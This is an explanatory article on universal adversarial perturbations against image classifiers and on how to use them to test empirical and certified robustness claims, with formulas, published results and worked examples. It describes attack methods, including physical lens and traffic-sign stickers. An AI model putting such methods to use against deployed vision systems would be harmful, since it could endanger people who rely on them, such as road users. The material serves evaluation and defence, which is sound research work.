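# Testing robustness claims of image classifiers with universal adversarial perturbations

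## Universal perturbations and the defences they are used to test

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "street sign". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make a classifier mislabel images that a person would still label easily. A universal adversarial perturbation, or universal perturbation for short, is one fixed pattern of such changes that causes errors on a large share of the images an attacker adds it to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first showed that such patterns exist for deep networks in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Researchers have since used them to attack classifiers and, as *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) notes, to evaluate how robust classifiers are.

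### Margins, norms and budgets

A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. An image with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary between two classes. An attacker looks for a change to the image that makes its margin negative.

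For a two-class linear classifier, where the sign of the score $w^\top x + b$ decides the class, the distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. No shorter change can alter the prediction (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Tiny changes to many pixel values can still add up. If every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction pushes the score towards the other class, the score moves by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which has well over 100,000 terms for an ordinary photograph.

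No such formula exists for neural networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that finding the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. So in practice nobody computes the size of that perturbation, the true distance, for a large network. Attackers search for a harmful change but may miss one that exists, and certifiers prove a safe distance that may be shorter than the true one.

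An attacker free to change pixels at will could simply paste in a picture of something else, so a robustness claim needs a limit on the size of the change. This limit is the budget, written $\varepsilon$. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the assumption behind it, which is that changes this small leave the true class of the image as it was. Most work measures size in one of two ways:

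- The max-pixel norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some papers write the same budget as 8, others as 0.031.
- The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8, by the reckoning of Cohen and colleagues.

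A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in the other. Universal attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, conventionally use a max-pixel budget of 10/255. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses this budget. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 10/255 has a Euclidean length of about 15, so a guarantee that holds up to a Euclidean length of 0.5 does not cover it.

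### One perturbation per image, or one for all

A per-image attack solves a fresh problem for every image. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the budget and computes how the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, depends on each pixel. He then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims the result back into the budget, and repeats. A universal attack has to find one perturbation $\delta$ for all images together. With $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images $x$ and their labels $y$, the quantities that the two attackers try to reach are

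$$\text{per-image:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$$\text{universal:}\quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

The two objectives differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. The per-image attack takes the maximum inside the average, so it can choose a different $\delta$ for each image, while the universal attack takes it outside and must use a single $\delta$ for all of them. Because the universal attacker has fewer options, a classifier that withstands every per-image perturbation within a budget also withstands every universal one, though the converse need not hold.

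The universal attacker also knows less. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) assumes that the attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients, but not the images to which the pattern will be added, only others from the same distribution. A fair test therefore measures success on held-out images, which were not used to compute the pattern.

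### The original definition and results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posted their paper in October 2016 and published it in 2017, the year by which most later work cites it. For a classifier $\hat{k}$ and images $x$ from a distribution $\mu$, they call a vector $v$ universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - t$$

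Here $\xi$ is the budget, and $t$ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The second condition counts changed labels, whether or not the original label was correct, which is one reason published success rates conflict. As Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) observe in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, $t$ has no natural cut-off, so "universal" is a matter of degree. *BackWeak* (2025), a study of backdoors in neural networks, still uses this definition.

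In the original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. With each pixel value changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, a single pattern changed the predicted label of 93.7% of the validation images for VGG-F, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 77.8% for VGG-19, the most resistant of the six networks they tried. The rates were almost the same on the images used to compute the patterns. Even 500 images, fewer than one per class, were enough to compute a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. Patterns computed on one network also worked on others. The one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

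These figures are out of date. They come from a first attempt at the attack, tested on undefended networks from 2015 or earlier. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) includes a table in which the best fooling ratio on VGG-16 is 97.4%, compared with 78.3% for the original method. The 2017 algorithm is therefore a weak test of a defence today. New attacks continue to appear, including the evolutionary search in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026).

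### Why one pattern can work on many images

Universal perturbations are to be expected with a two-class linear classifier. Its decision boundary is flat, so the shortest path across it runs along the same line for every image, and one pattern can push all the images on one side towards the other. Deep networks have curved boundaries in a space of many thousands of dimensions, and there is no obvious reason why the shortest path across should be similar for a picture of a dog and a picture of a lorry.

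Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how similar these directions are. For each validation image, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction of the network CaffeNet, scaled all these perturbations to the same length, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which indicate how many independent directions the columns effectively span, fell off much faster than they do for random directions. The shortest paths across the decision boundary therefore lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. As a check, they drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the predicted label of nearly 38% of new images, while a random vector of the same length from the whole space changed about 10%. They offer this as a partial explanation.

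The survey by Zhang and colleagues adds the explanation that a universal pattern carries the features of some class strongly enough to dominate the prediction, while the image underneath behaves like noise. Experiments by Park and colleagues on a ten-class subset of ImageNet fit this explanation well. When magnified, patterns computed to force a chosen class contained recognisable birds, cat heads and mushrooms, and the patches that fooled the network most often were also the most recognisable. The patterns kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas per-image perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. Mummadi and colleagues note that a universal perturbation, made without access to the picture, can only add structure of its own, whereas a per-image perturbation can weaken the edges and textures already there.

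### Why an attacker may prefer a universal pattern

An attacker computes a universal pattern only once and can then add it to any image, whereas a per-image attack needs each image in advance and a separate round of optimisation for it. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) remark in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal patterns therefore suit attackers who cannot compute on the spot, or who will choose the object to disguise later. Evidence is mixed on how well these patterns transfer to networks the attacker has never had access to. Shafahi and colleagues say they transfer well, but Park and colleagues found that their targeted universal patterns transferred clearly worse than per-image ones. Universal patterns are also more visible. On ImageNet, per-image perturbations of 2/255 often do considerable damage to an undefended network, while earlier universal attacks worked at 10/255.

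Because the pattern is the same for every image, an attacker can also produce it physically. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and fixed it over a camera lens, where the dots appear as faint blurs in every frame. They optimised the dots' position and colour so that the classifier would mistake objects of one class for another, such as a keyboard for a computer mouse. In video from a real camera, across five such pairs of classes, the stickers produced the intended wrong label about half the time and cut the classifier's accuracy to 27%. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applies the idea to traffic signs, using plain black or white stickers in the same position on every sign. Neither attack fits the definition above exactly. Each lens sticker targets a single class, and its translucent dots blend with the image instead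 of adding a fixed amount to each pixel, so robustness within a max-pixel budget does not guarantee robustness to these stickers.

### The defences

Cohen and colleagues divide defences into empirical ones, which seem robust because known attacks fail against them, and certified ones, which come with a proof. Adversarial training, its universal variant and input cleaning are empirical. Interval bounds, linear bounds and randomised smoothing give certificates.

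Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images. At each step the trainer runs a per-image attack, usually PGD, on the current batch and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. It is the most successful empirical defence, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in their 2021 survey that it was the only one that strong attackers with full access had not broken. It is designed to resist per-image attacks, but Weng and colleagues compared many universal attacks and found that it also helps against those. It takes more computing time than ordinary training, because every training step includes a multi-step attack, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues report clean accuracy of 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network and 87.25% for one trained against PGD.

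Universal adversarial training replaces the per-image perturbations with a shared one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal patterns beforehand and mixed them into the training images. A newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%, and further rounds brought no improvement. This is probably because the network adapts to those ten patterns and little else. Shafahi and colleagues instead update a single perturbation throughout training. After each update of the weights, they move the perturbation a step in the direction that raises the average loss on the batch, then trim it to the allowed size. This takes only twice the computation of ordinary training, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at 93.5% or above. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a perturbation updated so gradually can keep up with the changing weights. In their method, shared adversarial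 training, they split each batch into groups of, say, 64 images and compute a new perturbation for each group.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and work on the input. Akhtar, Liu and Mian proposed a perturbation rectifying network, a small network in front of the classifier that tries to remove the perturbation, and a detector that flags perturbed images. Borkar and colleagues repair the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and Ruan and Dai add extra "shadow" classifiers to reject suspicious inputs. The weakness lies in how the designers tested these defences. Mummadi and colleagues object that both the rectifying network and the shadow classifiers assume an attacker who does not know of the defence. Shafahi and colleagues add that, at least for per-image attacks, an attacker who knows of the defence can easily get past this kind of cleaning.

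Deterministic certificates track the set of all images within the budget through the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) does this with intervals. Every pixel value starts as a range from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns the midpoints $\mu$ of the ranges into $W\mu + b$ and their half-widths $r$ into $|W|r$, and a ReLU unit acts on each end of its range separately. If the lower end of the correct class's output score range is above the upper end of every other class's range, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, whether an attacker made it for that image or for all images.

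Interval bounds are quick to compute but loose, because they do not account for how values depend on one another. If two hidden units both copy the same pixel and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. Linear bounds avoid much of this looseness. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, encloses each activation function between two straight lines and works backwards through the layers until the bounds on the scores are linear functions of the pixels. Copies of the same pixel then cancel, and the worst case over the whole budget has a simple formula. Both methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify a safe image. Exact methods avoid this problem but become too slow for large networks. Certified accuracy has tended to be low. The best CIFAR-10 model of Gowal and colleagues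 had a verified error rate of 67.96% at 8/255, which leaves about 32% of images both correctly classified and certified. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) aims for a weaker guarantee that covers only perturbations shared by all inputs.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing one. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ many times over, runs the base classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$, and no other class exceeds $p_B$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

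$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified radius is about 0.58. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them from samples, 100,000 per image in the original experiments, and abstains when no class wins clearly enough. Each certificate then holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which is why smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) extends the guarantee beyond noise of equal strength in all directions; "universal" in that title describes the theory and has nothing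 to do with universal perturbations.

### What a complete robustness claim contains

Carlini and colleagues require a robustness claim to include a threat model that sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because no experiment could contradict a bare claim such as "our classifier is robust". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a short example of a testable claim, 90% accuracy when each pixel changes by at most 0.031 and the attacker has full access. A tester also needs the exact model, with all its settings, and the images used to measure the accuracy. For universal perturbations, the claim must also specify whether the attacker uses one pattern for all images or a new one for each.

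The table lists two published results in this form, an empirical one from Shafahi and colleagues and a certified one from Cohen and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | Empirical example | Certified example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Wide residual network after universal adversarial training | ResNet-50 smoothed with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 |
| Data | CIFAR-10 validation images | 500 ImageNet test images |
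| Norm and budget | Max-pixel, 8/255 | Euclidean, 0.5 (pixel values from 0 to 1) |
| Attacker | Full access to the model; one pattern for all images | Any attacker within the budget, per-image or universal |
| Number | 91.8% accuracy under universal attack | 49% certified accuracy, each certificate at 99.9% confidence |

Evaluators assume by default that the attacker knows everything about the defence. Carlini and colleagues borrow this assumption from cryptography, where the method is public and only a key is secret. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. For example, the defender can keep random noise secret if it is drawn afresh for each prediction, but not a fixed vector added to the outputs.

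An empirical robustness claim is overstated if an attack within the stated threat model brings accuracy below the stated number. This is always possible, because the number is measured only against certain attacks. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a "two". An attack that exceeds the budget or uses another norm may still be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because the defender never claimed to resist it.

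The clearest sign that a certified claim is overstated is a perturbation within the budget that changes a certified prediction. If the proof is deterministic, one such case means there is an error in the proof, the code or the arithmetic. If it is probabilistic, such cases count against it only when they are more frequent than the stated confidence allows. A claim can also be overstated when the proof is correct, if people take the proof to cover more than it does, such as a larger budget, a different norm, or the base classifier instead of the smoothed one.

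## What a universal attack can and cannot show about a robustness claim

Most published robustness claims concern per-image attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), for example, ranked more than 120 classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks, with the norm and perturbation budget fixed in advance. Adding one universal perturbation to every image is a weaker attack than the ones these claims cover. Its value as a test of such a claim therefore depends on how accuracy under the universal attack relates to accuracy under per-image attacks.

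### Expected, universal and adversarial risk

Mummadi and colleagues compare the two attackers by risk, which is the classifier's average loss over images $x$ with labels $y$. With $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget, they define three risks:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{\text{uni}} = \sup_{\xi\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x+\xi,\,y)\big]$$

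$$\rho_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\xi\in S} L(x+\xi,\,y)\Big]$$

Here "sup" is the least upper bound, in practice the maximum. Expected risk involves no attacker, and the other two are the universal and per-image objectives already given. Whatever the classifier, the three come in a fixed order:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} \le \rho_{\text{uni}} \le \rho_{\text{adv}}$$

The left-hand inequality requires $S$ to contain the zero perturbation. The universal attacker can then add nothing, which yields the expected risk, so his best choice yields at least as much. The right-hand inequality holds because, on each image, the loss under any fixed $\xi$ in $S$ is at most the largest loss that a perturbation in $S$ can cause on that image. The average loss over images under $\xi$ is therefore at most $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, and this is true of every $\xi$ in $S$, including the worst one. Mummadi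 and colleagues prove the same thing by contradiction, observing that a per-image attacker may always use the universal pattern on every image.

The proof works for any loss, but a verdict on a claimed accuracy needs the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Each risk is then an error rate, and subtracting it from 1 gives an accuracy. Writing $A$ for accuracy, the order reverses:

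$$A_{\text{adv}} \le A_{\text{uni}} \le A_{\text{clean}}$$

Accuracy under a universal attack can be much higher than accuracy under a per-image attack. Suppose a classifier is tested on two images, and it misclassifies one only if the image is made slightly brighter and the other only if the image is made slightly darker. A per-image attacker can fool it on both, so accuracy is zero. A universal attacker has to apply the same change to both images and can fool it on only one, so accuracy is 50%.

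Between per-image and universal attacks, an attacker can split the images into groups and fit one pattern to each, as Mummadi and colleagues do in shared adversarial training. Groups of one give the per-image attack. Merging groups reduces the attacker's options, so the risk can only fall, until a single group holds all the images. Accuracy computed with one pattern per small group is therefore closer to the per-image figure than accuracy computed with one pattern for the whole test set.

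### Why the test is one-sided

Nobody can compute $A_{\text{uni}}$ for a large network. A tester runs an attack, gets some pattern, and measures an accuracy $\hat{A}$ under it. Since that pattern may not be the worst one, $\hat{A}$ is at least $A_{\text{uni}}$. The distance from the measured accuracy to the per-image accuracy splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\hat{A} - A_{\text{adv}} = \underbrace{(\hat{A} - A_{\text{uni}})}_{\text{search gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{uni}} - A_{\text{adv}})}_{\text{sharing gap}}$$

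The search gap is how much weaker the attack is because the attacker searched badly, and the sharing gap is how much weaker it is because he must use one pattern for all images.

If $\hat{A}$ falls below the accuracy that a defender claims against per-image attacks, $A_{\text{adv}}$ must be below it too, and the claim is false. The tester does not have to show that the attack was strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one method that works but a defender has to show that none does.

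If $\hat{A}$ stays high, either gap may be the reason. The sharing gap alone can hide most of a classifier's weakness. Shafahi and colleagues measured 86.1% accuracy for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network under a universal attack, but *Obfuscated Gradients* reports 47% for the same kind of network under per-image attacks with the same budget. A universal attack can even rank two models in the wrong order for a per-image claim. Mummadi and colleagues trained two networks to label every pixel of a street scene, then looked for the smallest budget at which an attacker could make each network output the labeling the attacker chose. Universal attacks needed 111.7/255 against the network trained on shared perturbations and 62.5/255 against the one trained on per-image perturbations. Per-image attacks reversed the order, needing 5.9/255 and 11/255 respectively.

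The search gap can be just as large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the per-image version of this gap "obscurity", the difference between the true adversarial risk and the risk measured with a particular attack. For one defence on CIFAR-10, they measured an obscurity of more than 65 percentage points. They advise asking whether the evaluation would detect harmful inputs if they existed, which is easier to reason about than whether they exist.

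*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) shows how much measured robustness to a universal attack can depend on where the attack starts its search. The paper tests a network that had undergone universal adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. The attack replaces a square covering about 14% of each image with one fixed patch. It does not limit how much each pixel can change, but the same reasoning applies to attacks that do. Accuracy was 49% on clean images and 41% when the attack started from a random patch, which made the defence look sound. When the same attack started from a crop of a real image, accuracy fell to 9%.

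### Claims about universal perturbations only

Some defenders claim robustness to universal perturbations and nothing more. The sharing gap is then irrelevant, because $A_{\text{uni}}$ is the claimed quantity. A failed attack still leaves the search gap, so it gives an upper bound on the true accuracy. A lower bound takes a proof. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, were the first to compute one specifically for perturbations shared by all images. A per-image certificate also serves, though usually less tightly. For any given set of images, the quantities line up as follows:

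$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; A_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; A_{\text{uni}} \;\le\; \hat{A}$$

A certified universal accuracy also lies below $A_{\text{uni}}$, but may be above or below $A_{\text{adv}}$. If the accuracy measured under a universal attack falls below either kind of certified accuracy, something in the certificate is wrong. Zeng and colleagues ran this check on handwritten-digit classifiers with three universal attacks, and accuracy stayed above the certified bound under all three.

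The two bounds can be far apart. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) reports a defence for CIFAR-10 that lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy under universal attack at 8/255, and calls the model "almost immune". *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* reports 94.91% clean accuracy and 1.51% certified universal accuracy for the same defence. The true universal accuracy could lie almost anywhere between 1.51% and about 94.8%. The low figure is not evidence of weakness, because the certifier is conservative and took the worst pattern separately for each group of five images, which lowers the average further. The high figure shows only that one attack failed, so it does not justify the word "immune" either.

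A tester can also fix the error rate and search for the smallest budget that produces it. Mummadi and colleagues did this for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and found a pattern of size 14.9/255 that caused errors on 75% of images. The smallest budget that achieves this is therefore at most 14.9/255, since a stronger attack might find a smaller pattern.

### A worked example with 600 certificates

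Suppose a defender publishes results on 1,000 images at a budget of 8/255. The classifier labels 600 of them correctly and has a deterministic per-image certificate for each of those 600, but none for the other 400. A tester finds a universal perturbation within 8/255, adds it to all 1,000 images and counts the correct predictions.

If accuracy on the 1,000 images is 55%, the classifier gets 450 wrong. Only 400 images lack a certificate, so at least 50 of the wrong ones have certificates that failed. The tester can conclude this from two published totals without knowing which images were certified. In general, the number of failed certificates is at least the number of certified images minus the number of correct predictions.

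Suppose a classifier has certificates for 600 of 1,000 test images, and its accuracy is 70% under a universal perturbation within the certified size. All 300 errors may be among the 400 uncertified images, so the accuracy alone doesn't show whether any certificate failed. Each certificate is a claim about a particular image, so the tester must check all 600. If 297 errors fall on uncertified images and three on certified ones, accuracy is still ten points above the certified 60%, but three certificates have failed, and one failure would have been enough to refute the claim. A tester therefore needs the list of certified images from the defender and should save every prediction.

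If each randomised smoothing certificate has 99.9% confidence, the expected number of false certificates among 600 is at most 0.6. Fifty failures would refute the claim, but three or more could occur by chance in about one test in forty.

For a per-image claim, the tester may also pool the results of several patterns and count an image as fooled if any of them fools it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this whenever an evaluator runs more than one attack. Pooling does not work for a universal claim, where the number to report is the accuracy under the single worst pattern. Suppose a classifier gets every clean image right, and ten patterns each fool it on 5% of the images, with no overlap. Together they show that accuracy under per-image attack is at most 50%, but accuracy under any one of the patterns is still 95%.

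A universal certificate guarantees that a minimum number of images survive any one pattern, but the survivors may differ from pattern to pattern. If it guarantees at least 600 of 1,000 images, a tester can contradict it only by finding a single pattern that fewer than 600 survive.

### What each result allows a tester to conclude

The table assumes that the attack and the claim agree on the model, norm, budget and images.

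| Type of claim | Accuracy under universal attack is below the claimed figure | Accuracy under universal attack is at or above the claimed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical, against per-image attacks | The claim is false. | Almost nothing. The claim still needs strong per-image attacks. |
| Empirical, against universal perturbations only | The claim is false. | The measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Support for the claim is as good as the attack. |
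| Certified, per image | The certificate has failed on at least as many images as the shortfall. | The total proves nothing. Any certified image with a changed prediction refutes a deterministic certificate. |
| Certified, universal | The proof, the code or the arithmetic contains an error. | The true accuracy lies between the certified figure and the measured one. |

### Mismatches that void a test

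An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it meets the conditions of that claim. The most common mismatch is in the perturbation budget. Shafahi and colleagues note that per-image defences on ImageNet aim at smaller perturbations than the 10/255 usual for universal attacks. If a universal pattern of size 10/255 breaks a classifier, that does not contradict a claim of robustness at 4/255. An attack that succeeds with a smaller perturbation than the claim allows is still a refutation, since a pattern of size 4/255 is also within a budget of 8/255.

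The tester should measure the finished pattern in the norm that the claim uses. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 pixel values, a limit on the change to each value guarantees a Euclidean budget of 0.5 only if the limit is below about 2.3/255.

Preprocessing can cause errors that are harder to notice. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, often around 0.2 to 0.25, before the first layer. A tester who adds a pattern of 8/255 after this step changes the original pixels by only about 2/255, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. Rescaling the pattern in the wrong direction takes it over budget and makes the classifier look less robust than it is. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, avoids the problem by adding the pattern to the raw camera image before each model crops and resizes it.

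Testers usually clip the perturbed image to the valid pixel range of 0 to 255, so very dark or very bright areas change by less than the full perturbation. Clipping does not invalidate a test of a per-image claim, because the clipped change is still within the budget. But the change is no longer identical on every image, so a universal certificate that covers only identical changes may not apply.

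The images have to match as well. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof of robustness covers only the particular images it was computed for. If the tester in the example draws 1,000 new images and measures 55%, that result does not contradict any of the 600 certificates. The five-point drop from the published 60% is about 2.3 standard errors, which is a reason to doubt that the published figure holds for images in general.

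What a universal attack shows also depends on which images the attacker used to compute the pattern. For a per-image claim, the attacker may use the test images themselves, since a per-image attacker sees them anyway. The attacker may also use them against a universal certificate on a fixed set of images, because the certificate covers every pattern, however it was found. An empirical universal claim usually assumes that the attacker has not seen the test images, and a pattern fitted to them violates that assumption.

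### Why use the weaker attack at all

Although per-image attacks are stronger, one reason to test universal attacks as well is that they can be more realistic. *Cross-Input Certified Training* argues that a defender is too conservative if they assume attackers can compute a perturbation on the spot when they cannot. Mummadi and colleagues point to earlier work in which a universal perturbation hid nearby pedestrians from a network that labels street scenes, which could mislead an emergency braking system. They also argue that defenders who have had limited success against per-image attackers may still succeed against weaker ones. But robustness to universal attacks is enough only if real attackers cannot carry out per-image ones. *Cross-Input Certified Training* warns of a false sense of security wherever per-image attacks are feasible. They are clearly feasible against a classifier that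 screens uploaded pictures, because the uploader has the picture and can spend as long as they like altering it.

Saving computation is a weaker argument for universal attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest about ten random starts for a per-image attack and expect convergence within 100 to 1,000 steps at 8/255. On 10,000 images, that means at least ten million gradient computations. The universal attack that Mummadi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 took 200 steps on batches of 16 images, or 3,200 gradient computations for each perturbation budget they tried, plus one prediction per test image. But evaluators work offline and seldom need this saving. The length of the *RobustBench* ranking suggests that per-image testing is practical, at least for research models.

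If universal patterns transfer between models, a tester without access to a model's weights could use a pattern computed on another model. So could an attacker placing patches by the roadside, who may not know which model a passing car uses, as *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. *BackWeak* describes universal perturbations as often effective across architectures, and *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports good transfer among five ImageNet networks for patterns computed from 500 images. *Off the Rails* found much less transfer between four driving planners, tested in all twelve combinations. Transfer was partial within one family of models and close to zero between different architectures. Planners are not classifiers, but this result is a reason not to rely on transfer. Uesato and colleagues give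 an example of a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transferred per-image attack but had a true accuracy of 0% under attack. A transferred pattern that works refutes a robustness claim as well as any other attack, but a failed transfer is very weak evidence of robustness.

The best reason to add a universal attack to a per-image evaluation is that it can reveal a fault in that evaluation. PGD follows the gradient at each test image, and some defences make that gradient useless without removing the harmful perturbations, which is known as gradient masking. PGD then stalls, and the defence appears to work. A universal pattern is computed beforehand, so it needs no gradient at the test image. By the inequality above, a per-image attack that finds a harmful perturbation wherever one exists leaves accuracy no higher than a universal attack does at the same budget. If PGD leaves accuracy at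 65% and a universal pattern leaves it at 50%, PGD has missed harmful perturbations on at least 15% of the images. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists similar reversals as signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or an attack without gradients that beats one with full access.

Masking can also defeat this check if the tester computes the universal pattern from the defended model's gradients on other images, because both attacks may then fail. The tester should therefore also compute a pattern in a way that masking does not affect, such as from an undefended copy of the network or with a search that uses only predicted labels. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image as well as on average. If the universal pattern fools the model on an image and PGD does not, PGD failed on that image, which makes it a good place to start fixing PGD.

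## Choosing which success rate to measure

In a test with a universal perturbation, the classifier labels each image twice, once without the perturbation and once with it. Researchers summarize these pairs of labels in different ways, so the same experiment can yield a "success rate" of 30%, 33% or 35%. Not all of these rates can be compared with a claimed accuracy.

### Six measures and a worked example

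Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label that the classifier predicts for an image $x$, $y_i$ the correct label of test image $x_i$, and $N$ the number of test images. The sign # stands for the number of images that meet a condition. The fooling ratio of a pattern $\delta$ is the share of images whose predicted label changes:

$$F(\delta) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{k}(x_i+\delta) \ne \hat{k}(x_i)\}}{N}$$

The attack success rate leaves out the images that the classifier got wrong to begin with:

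$$\mathrm{ASR}(\delta) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{k}(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } \hat{k}(x_i+\delta) \ne y_i\}}{\#\{i : \hat{k}(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

Error under attack is the share of all images with a wrong label after the perturbation, and the accuracy drop is the part of that error that was not there before:

$$E(\delta) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{k}(x_i+\delta) \ne y_i\}}{N} \qquad\qquad D(\delta) = E(\delta) - E(0)$$

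Accuracy under universal attack is $1 - E(\delta)$. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ needs the targeted success rate, which leaves out the images that really belong to class $t$:

$$T_t(\delta) = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \ne t \text{ and } \hat{k}(x_i+\delta) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \ne t\}}$$

Finally, a tester can fix an error rate $\tau$ and look for the smallest budget at which some pattern reaches it:

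$$\varepsilon_{\text{uni}}(\tau) = \min\Big\{\varepsilon : \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} E(\delta) \ge \tau\Big\}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a universal perturbation makes it mislabel 270 of those 900. Of the 100 images it already mislabeled, 40 get a different wrong label, 20 get the correct label and 40 keep the label they had. In total, 330 labels change and 350 images end up mislabeled.

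| Measure | Question | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | How often does the pattern change the prediction? | 330/1,000 = 33% |
| Attack success rate | How many correct predictions does the pattern destroy? | 270/900 = 30% |
| Error under attack | How often is the classifier wrong when the pattern is present? | 350/1,000 = 35% |
| Accuracy drop | How much worse is the classifier than without the pattern? | 90% − 65% = 25 points |
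| Targeted success | How often does the attacker get the label he wants? | Needs the new labels |
| Smallest budget for a set error rate | How large must a pattern be to do this much damage? | Needs attacks at several budgets |

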